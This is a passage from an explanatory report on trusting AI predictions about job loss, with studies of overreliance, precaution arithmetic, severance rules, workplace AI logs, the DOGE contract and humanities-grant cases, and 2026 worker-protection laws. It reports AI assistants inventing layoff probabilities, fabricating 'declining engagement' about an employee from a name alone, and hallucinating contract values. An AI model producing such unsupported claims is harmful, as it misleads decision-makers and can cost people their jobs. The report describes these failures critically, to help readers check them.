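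Participants who were more interested in their own investing behaviour rated the predictions as more valid, by 0.27 points for each step on a five-point scale of interest. If the same is true of jobs, the employees who most want an answer may also be the easiest to convince. The experiment didn't compare vague predictions with specific ones, so it can't show how much of the belief came from vagueness.

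Stories about accurate predictions are also misleading. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 social media posts about using chatbots to tell fortunes, and 23% concerned careers. One user reported starting a new job after the chatbot had predicted an offer that month. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) points out that people are more motivated to post about an astonishing success than about a dull or incorrect prediction.

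### Confident wording and long explanations

The prediction of an April closure is too specific for the Barnum effect to explain why Dana might believe it, but its confident wording may. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. When the opening expressed near-certainty, they relied on the AI about 65% of the time.

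In a separate test, GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it had worded this strongly. That model is now old, so the error rate is out of date. A more lasting concern is that, according to Rathi and colleagues, people rely even more on plain statements that express neither certainty nor doubt, such as "The company will close the program in April."

Explanations can increase trust too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and its confidence, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

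*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap for 28 people who tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. A paragraph about budget reviews and automation could also make Dana surer of the April date without giving her a better reason to believe it.

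### When an admission of doubt helps

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations that began "I am not sure" made people less confident in the answer. This is useful only if the model's wrong answers are worded with more doubt than its right ones.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people and a puzzle. An AI had followed instructions to place a piece, and participants, most of whom couldn't see the board, had to decide from its message whether to accept the move.

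| What the AI's message contained | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its original wording | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus doubt about some moves the researchers knew were wrong | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus doubt whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

Well-placed doubt helped a great deal, but placing it required researchers who already knew the answers. Compared with the description alone, doubt based on the model's own uncertainty discouraged people from more correct moves than wrong ones. The precise description didn't require knowing the answers, and it helped because people could compare it with the instruction. For Dana, the equivalent is an assistant that states exactly which facts it used, so she can compare them with what she knows.

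General warnings are less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a standing disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied. Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that more specific information about risks generally lowered trust in chatbots for health questions more than a generic disclaimer did. But people still preferred a chatbot to a search engine for emotional companionship, whichever warning they had read. An employee who asks about layoffs may want companionship as well as a forecast.

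### Why experience may not correct the mistake

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps getting things wrong depends on whether they learn the right answers. Students discussed five science and logic questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told which answers to defend. For some students it defended the right answer to all of the first four questions, and for others the wrong answer to all four. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about.

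| Did students see the correct answer after each discussion? | Persuaded on the fifth question by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 61% |
| No | 90% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference. Even with feedback, the assistant with the bad record still persuaded most students. Students were easier to persuade when they were less sure of their own answers, which is another reason for Dana to write down her estimate before she asks.

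Jones and colleagues name career advice as an area where feedback may come too late to learn from. Dana has one prediction to check, and she won't get the result until June. If she resigns in February because of it, she may never learn whether she would have kept her job.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best evidence so far that people act on such predictions comes from a small study in which Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used chatbots for fortune-telling. One was seriously considering resigning but stayed after the chatbot advised against leaving that year. Another was already inclined to stay in their department and became more comfortable doing so. The researchers concluded that the predictions mostly reinforced existing preferences and sometimes changed the timing of a decision. That timing matters a good deal to someone facing a possible layoff.

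A simple rule can show how much a probability should affect what Dana does. Suppose a precaution costs C and would save her L if she lost her job. If the chance of losing it is p, the precaution saves her p × L on average, so it is worth taking when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose a $1,000 course would help Dana find work sooner after a layoff, saving her $10,000 in lost pay. The threshold is 1,000/10,000, or 10%.

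| Chance of losing the job | Average saving | Is the $1,000 course worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (the base rate) | $600 | No |
| 16% (with the hiring freeze) | $1,600 | Yes |
| 80% (invented by the assistant) | $8,000 | Yes, and it would seem worthwhile at any price up to $8,000 |

For this decision, Dana only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 10%. Starting from the base rate, the probability passes 10% if hiring freezes are at least 1.8 times as common among people who go on to lose their jobs as among people who keep them. The 16% estimate is based on an assumed ratio of 3. If she thinks the true ratio could easily be 1.5, she has no clear case for taking the course.

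L is only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the course had a 50% chance of helping, its average value after a layoff would be $5,000 and the threshold would rise to 20%. The rule also gives every dollar the same weight. Someone with no savings could lose their home if they lost $10,000, so they might reasonably pay $1,000 at a 6% risk, just as people buy insurance.

Many sensible precautions take so little time or money that the forecast hardly matters. If Dana values an evening at $50, and spending one on updating her CV would save her $1,000 after a layoff, the update is worthwhile if her chance of being laid off is above 5%. The base rate of layoffs is already high enough to justify it.

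### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose the right figure is 16%, but the assistant's estimate is 80%. Dana might pay $8,000 for a precaution worth $1,600 to her. If the estimate is 1%, she skips the course and gives up an average of $600. But if she then loses her job, she is $9,000 worse off than if she had taken the course.

A false alarm can also change how someone behaves at work. If Dana stops volunteering for projects because she expects to leave, she may give her manager a reason to choose her for a layoff. Lee proposes an experiment to test whether AI predictions can be self-fulfilling in this way, but the thesis includes only its plan, not results.

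Even if a 16% risk of losing her job makes the course worth taking, Dana will probably keep the job and feel she wasted the money.

### Quitting before the layoff

Resigning is the most expensive response to a prediction, and an employee who resigns can miss out on money that a layoff would have brought. In the United States, unemployment benefits generally go to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Someone who quits usually has to show good cause, which each state defines. Federal law doesn't generally require severance pay, so it depends mainly on the employer's policy or the employee's contract, and many policies exclude people who resign. In Britain, statutory redundancy pay generally requires two years' service and a dismissal for redundancy, so an employee who resigns because of a rumour will usually get none.

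If Dana's employer would pay her $9,600 in severance after a layoff and nothing if she resigned, quitting now would cost her this much on average:

At a 16% risk: 0.16 × $9,600 = $1,536

At an 80% risk: 0.80 × $9,600 = $7,680

So the more firmly she believes the prediction, the more severance she should expect to lose by leaving first. She would also lose her wages until June and any chance of a voluntary severance offer. A firm job offer changes the calculation because the new salary would replace her current one. Looking for a job while still employed costs her far less than resigning to look for one.

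The rules can differ again for someone who has received a layoff notice but wants to leave before the final day. Before resigning, Dana should read her contract, the company's severance policy and her state unemployment agency's website.

### Better things to ask for

An assistant can help with most of these decisions without predicting anything. If Dana still wants a forecast, she can use the earlier request that allows "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise, she could start by asking for evidence on both sides:

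> List signs that my program will continue after June and signs that it will close. Include only signs I could check with a yes or no. For each one, tell me how often I'd see it at a workplace where nothing was wrong.

The last sentence guards against the Barnum effect. "Management has been communicating less" is true of most workplaces at some point, but "nobody has started the renewal application, and it's due in three weeks" is true of very few.

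Some evidence supports asking the assistant to argue both for and against its prediction. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged AI answers to difficult exam problems, half of which were wrong. When people saw only the answers, they accepted 60% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. An explanation in favour of the answer raised both figures, to 74% and 58%. Arguments for and against raised acceptance of correct answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance, but asking for both sides takes little effort.

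An assistant is also well suited to questions about contracts and notice rules, because the answer is in a text Dana can read. She could paste in a clause and ask what it means, which sentence the assistant is relying on and what the clause leaves open. For a legal rule, she should give her state and the size of her employer, ask for a link to the official text, and read it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources.

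The assistant can also help her prepare to talk to her manager, who may know the answer but not be free to share it. "Am I going to be laid off?" invites a quick "not that I know of". Questions about dates and money are easier to answer honestly:

- When does the funder decide on renewal, and who is writing the application?
- Does next year's budget include the program after 30 June?
- If the grant ends, could another budget pay for my post?
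- When would you expect to be able to tell me more?

Finally, Dana could ask for a plan that covers several outcomes, without asking which is most likely. It might look like this:

| If this happens | Dana would | She can prepare now by |
|---|---|---|
| The funder renews the grant | Stay, and ask how long the new funding lasts | Noting the date of the decision |
| The grant ends but the company offers her another post | Compare the pay, duties and security with jobs elsewhere | Updating her CV and finding out which teams are hiring |
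| She loses her job | Apply for benefits promptly and read any severance agreement before signing it | Checking the severance policy and setting aside some savings |

Most of the steps in the last column are useful whatever happens. The plan should also set a date for moving to the next step. For example, she might plan to apply for jobs if the funder hasn't confirmed renewal by the end of March. Setting a date helps protect her against false reassurance, because she will act on it even if an assistant has told her not to worry.

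### What an employer may be able to read

Dana should think about where she types these requests. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft's compliance software audits every Copilot interaction. Copies of the user's questions and Copilot's answers go into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. According to OpenAI's documentation for business customers, its work logs also record users' prompts and the replies. So if Dana asks Copilot whether she should look for another job, her employer may be able to find the question months later.

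That doesn't mean anyone is looking. As of 30 September 2026, Illingworth knew of no proven case in which an employer had disciplined someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool. But employers have disciplined people over other workplace messages. After one report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, the British telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two employees. Both won unfair dismissal claims, but it took them a year.

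Dana can plan a job search more safely from a personal account on her own phone or computer. Sharing company documents there is riskier, since pasting in a confidential budget could break her employer's rules and give it a real reason to dismiss her. She can usually get the same help by asking in general terms, such as what tends to happen to staff when a one-year training grant ends.

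## When employers rely on model claims about staff and programs

The logs that could show Dana's employer her questions would also include her manager's. A manager can ask an assistant which staff are likely to leave, whose work is slipping, or which program the company could do without. The assistant may have no more information about Dana than it had about her employer's plans. A wrong answer given to her manager can do more damage than one given to Dana, because the manager has the power to act on it and Dana may never see it.

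### What managers report

Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers with direct reports. About 65% used AI at work, most often ChatGPT, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people under them. The survey's figures on raises and layoffs cover only the managers who used AI for such decisions, about 61% of the sample. The last column below converts these figures to shares of all the managers surveyed.

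| Use of AI | Managers who use AI to manage staff | All managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Determining raises | 78% | 48% |
| Determining promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Determining layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Determining terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Letting AI decide without human input "often" or "all the time" | 21% | 13% |

These figures are probably too high. Resume Builder, a careers website, commissioned the poll from an online panel and gains publicity from striking results. "Using AI to determine layoffs" could mean anything from asking for a list of names to editing a letter. It is also odd that two-thirds of these managers had used AI for layoffs, since many managers go years without laying anyone off.

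One heading on the page says that one in four managers have replaced their direct reports with AI, but the figures below it show at most a fifth of the managers who use AI to manage staff, or about one in eight of the whole sample. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), an account of the poll by employment lawyers, begins with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

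Even if the true share for layoffs were only a quarter of the reported share, it would be about one manager in ten. Only 32% of the managers who used AI to manage people had formal training in doing so ethically, and 24% had no training at all. An employer can learn more reliably what its own managers do from its logs than from any poll.

### How a guess gets into a personnel file

Suppose Dana's manager has to complete a staffing review of eight people by Friday. The form has boxes for each person's risk of leaving and the reason. He pastes the names and job titles into an assistant and asks it to fill them in. For Dana, it writes "High. Shows signs of declining engagement."

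A name and a job title provide no evidence for that. Still, this kind of answer is to be expected, since Usman's required fields led to invented customer moods and the models in Sun and colleagues' test often made unsupported claims about people.

The manager thinks the assistant's assessment sounds right because Dana has been quiet lately, so he submits the form. HR copies the form's contents into a spreadsheet but leaves out the chat. In February, a director who has to cut three of the eight posts reads "High risk of leaving; declining engagement" beside Dana's name and takes it for her manager's observation. The director may think it considerate to choose Dana, since she appears to be leaving anyway.

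The claim has come to seem more authoritative at each step, though no one has added any evidence for it. If HR later asks an assistant with access to the spreadsheet about Dana, the assistant may repeat the claim and cite the spreadsheet, just as it might repeat a mistaken note in its memory.

A false label can also appear to come true. If the company stops offering Dana training because it expects her to leave, and she leaves as a result, anyone who checks the record will conclude that the assistant was right.

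### Statistical models of staff turnover

Employers were predicting resignations with statistical models long before chatbots. These turnover models are trained on a company's own records, such as pay, length of service and time since the last promotion, and on who later left. A company can train one on records up to 2024, have it predict departures in 2025, and count the mistakes. It could test a chatbot's guesses the same way, but a manager who asks once and copies the answer into a form hasn't checked how often the chatbot is wrong.

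Many published accuracy figures for turnover models come from the same demonstration dataset, IBM HR Analytics. IBM's data scientists invented all 1,470 employees in it, including the 237 who leave. A high score on this dataset shows that a method can recover patterns in invented data, but it doesn't show that the method can predict who will resign from a real company.

As with layoffs, always predicting the common outcome scores well: "nobody leaves" is right for 84% of IBM's imaginary employees. Suppose 16% of the 400 people at Dana's company leave in a year, and the company has a model that is 88% accurate. Its results might look like this:

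| | Model predicts "leave" | Model predicts "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 64 people who leave | 32 | 32 |
| 336 people who stay | 17 | 319 |

The model was right about 351 of the 400 people. But about a third of the people it flagged as leaving weren't, and it missed half of those who were.

Some researchers accidentally inflate their models' test scores. Before setting aside the test cases, they balance the data by generating extra records of employees who left, so near-copies of the training cases end up in the test.

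A tested turnover model can help a company decide where to look for problems with pay or workload. It is a poor guide to layoffs because it predicts who will resign, not how well anyone works. It can also learn patterns that an employer can't legally act on, such as people leaving more often after parental leave.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Employers and funders also use models to decide which programs to keep. In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which Elon Musk then ran, used one to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged and showed them to about six experts in AI and procurement, who all said the code was flawed.

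Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no health care or government experience, finished the first version of the code on his second day. It gave an older OpenAI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model extracted details such as total value and judged whether the department needed the service. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

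The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, or over $34 billion in total. Some were actually worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in public databases, and sorting the results by value would have revealed the repeated number.

ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, but also reports that the model returned the wrong amount when a contract contained several. Checking the contract catches both misreadings, where the model took a figure from the wrong line, and fabrications, where the figure appears nowhere in the contract.

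Other errors were matters of judgement, which the model could make even if it described a contract accurately. Lavingia's instructions told the model to spare "direct patient care" but didn't explain how the department works or which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged a core part of the department's own purchasing system. It also flagged a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments, and the department cancelled it.

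It is unclear how much harm the tool did. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but did not show that a wrong value had caused any of the cancellations. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, but said that staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody ended a contract without human review. The department's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

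That review may not have been thorough. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend contracts DOGE had picked out, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica also reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the government revoked more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and others. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of the resulting court case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, describes how DOGE staff chose which grants to revoke. They searched grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". They also asked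 ChatGPT which grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion, and it flagged grants because they concerned particular races, ethnicities, religions or genders.

Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal district court in Manhattan, permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, she held that the law that created the NEH did not authorise the terminations and that they violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The case is now before a federal appeals court, which may overturn her ruling.

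The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". An employer that blamed a chatbot for an unlawful layoff would probably fail too, although her ruling is about government action and doesn't bind private companies.

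ChatGPT may have mislabelled some of the grants, but none of McMahon's grounds depends on that. The terminations would have been unlawful even if every label had been correct, because people had chosen an unlawful reason for ending the grants.

| Type of error | Example | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A $35,000 contract valued at $34 million | Looking up the contract in a public database |
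| Missing information | A judgement made from the first 2,500 words | Reading the whole contract |
| Poor judgement | Treating the upkeep of a research device as inessential | Asking the people who use it |
| Unlawful criterion | Ending grants because they concern race or gender | Asking a lawyer about the criterion before applying it |

A more capable model would make fewer errors of the first kind and perhaps fewer of the second and third, but it would be just as likely to apply an unlawful criterion and would apply it more thoroughly.

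### What a worker can demand

In most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone for a mistaken reason, as long as the reason isn't an unlawful one. So an invented note about Dana's engagement would not by itself make her layoff illegal. Her other rights depend on where she works. This was the position in December 2026:

| Law | When it applies | What an affected worker can demand |
|---|---|---|
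| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European Union | Now | A copy of their personal data and correction of errors; human intervention in a fully automated decision |
| AI Act, European Union | Employment duties from 2 December 2027 | Notice that the employer uses a high-risk system, and an explanation of its part in a decision |
| Privacy rules, California | Duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation, and a right to opt out or appeal to a person |
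| Senate Bill 26-189, Colorado | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of factual errors, and human review |
| Human Rights Act, Illinois | Now | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a remedy for discrimination |

The GDPR requires employers to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase what is wrong. If Dana worked in Dublin, she could ask for a copy of the staffing review, and her employer would normally have a month to reply. She could have a false statement about missed deadlines corrected. The prediction that she is "likely to leave" is harder to challenge because it isn't yet true or false, but she could ask her employer to add a statement that the claim came from an AI model and that no record supports it.

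Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. An employer's defence that a manager made the final choice has been weaker since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning may apply to a turnover score that managers almost always follow.

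The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions on promotion, termination or performance. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system an employer uses counts as high-risk. A scheduling tool, for example, might not.

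Once the duties apply, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The omnibus did not postpone the Act's right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. Workers therefore probably can't rely on it before then.

The delay could last longer for some workers. These duties generally don't apply to systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Employers must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI at work. An employer whose managers use chatbots for staffing reviews without any guidance would struggle to show that it has done this.

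California's privacy law applies to larger for-profit businesses and covers their employees. Workers can already ask to see and correct their personal information, including inferences an employer has drawn to build a profile of them. Dana could therefore ask for the note about her engagement.

From January, employers must also give notice before using automated technology for decisions about things like pay, promotion or termination, and must explain its use on request. Workers can opt out in some cases, but not if the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. These duties apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a manager understands the output, weighs it against other information and has the power to reject it. Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination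 law to automated systems.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a tool if its output affects a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, even when a person makes the final choice. If a Colorado employer used such a tool to select Dana for a layoff on 15 April, the employer would have to explain the tool's role by 15 May. She could then ask which kinds of personal data the tool had used, have factual errors corrected, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

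Her right to correction would not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She could therefore correct an invented absence but not an invented flight risk, although both came from the same guess. Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights, and employers will often get 60 days to fix a violation first. If management chose her in November 2026 but did not announce the decision until April, it might argue that the decision came too early for the law to apply.

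The act also exempts some chatbots. One condition is that nobody intended the chatbot for such decisions, and another is that an acceptable use policy prohibits using it for them. A manager who breaks the policy by asking a chatbot whom to lay off arguably intends that use, but a court or the attorney general would have to decide.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or discharge, and the law bars uses that have a discriminatory effect. An older state law on personnel records may help employees more when an AI has made up a claim about them. It lets them inspect many of the records used in such decisions and attach a written reply to anything they dispute, though it exempts some staff-planning documents.

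These laws protect people rather than programs, so if a model misread the training budget and the company closed Dana's program as a result, she would have little ground for demanding an explanation. Her rights would start when the company chose who would lose a job because of the closure.

### Checks an employer needs

Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to start by identifying which of their tools the new law may cover and what notices, records and reviews it may require. An employer should include ordinary chatbots in that list, since ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of the AI-using managers in the Resume Builder survey.

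The Colorado act's definition of "meaningful human review" is a good standard for employers anywhere. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training in how to review it, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

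Checking a model's claim depends mostly on primary evidence. For a claim of "declining engagement", that might be missed deadlines or written feedback from before the manager asked the assistant. If the reviewer finds none, the employer should delete the claim rather than keep it with a caveat, because the next person to copy it may leave out the caveat.

Employers can also prevent some fabrications by using a form with a "no evidence" option and a box for the source, so that the assistant and the manager can leave a gap instead of making something up. HR can test an assistant by giving it only the name and job title of an invented employee. If it describes the person's attitude to work, managers shouldn't use it for reviews as currently set up. Predictions that stay on file should include the date they were made, the name of the tool and an expiry date.

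With a long list, someone should look for repeated values and then check a random sample against the original documents. If 10% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A single mistake among the 30 entries is reason enough to check the rest before anyone loses a contract or a job. Even if all 30 are correct, the rest may still contain rare errors.

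Employees should also see the factual claims about them before the decision, with enough time and space to answer. Dana might be able to explain in two sentences that she missed the planning meetings because the company had sent her to another site. Her manager may have forgotten that, and he couldn't have learned it from the assistant.

### Using AI to make decisions more consistent

A manager's unaided judgement is not very reliable either. Managers have favourites and remember recent work better than older work. Research on hiring has generally found that a fixed rule for combining test scores predicts job performance better than a person's overall impression of the same scores. Officials also had only 30 days to review 90,000 contracts, by Lavingia's count, and he had a point that nobody could do that by hand.

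A model can help with both problems if people use it to check their decisions, not to make them. Suppose the director must choose which five of the eight posts to keep, and has written down the criteria and the reasons for each choice. An assistant could flag any reason that doesn't cite a record, or point out that late reports counted against Dana but not against a colleague who filed even later. It could also sort contracts so that staff read the most likely candidates for cancellation first, as long as staff do read them.

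The assistant will make mistakes in these tasks too, but they are easier to catch because someone can check each one against a document. Applying a bad criterion consistently also does more harm, as the humanities grants show, so people need to agree on the criteria before a model applies them to anyone. If the director instead asks which three of the eight to let go, the assistant will probably name three, even if the files contain no reason to choose them.
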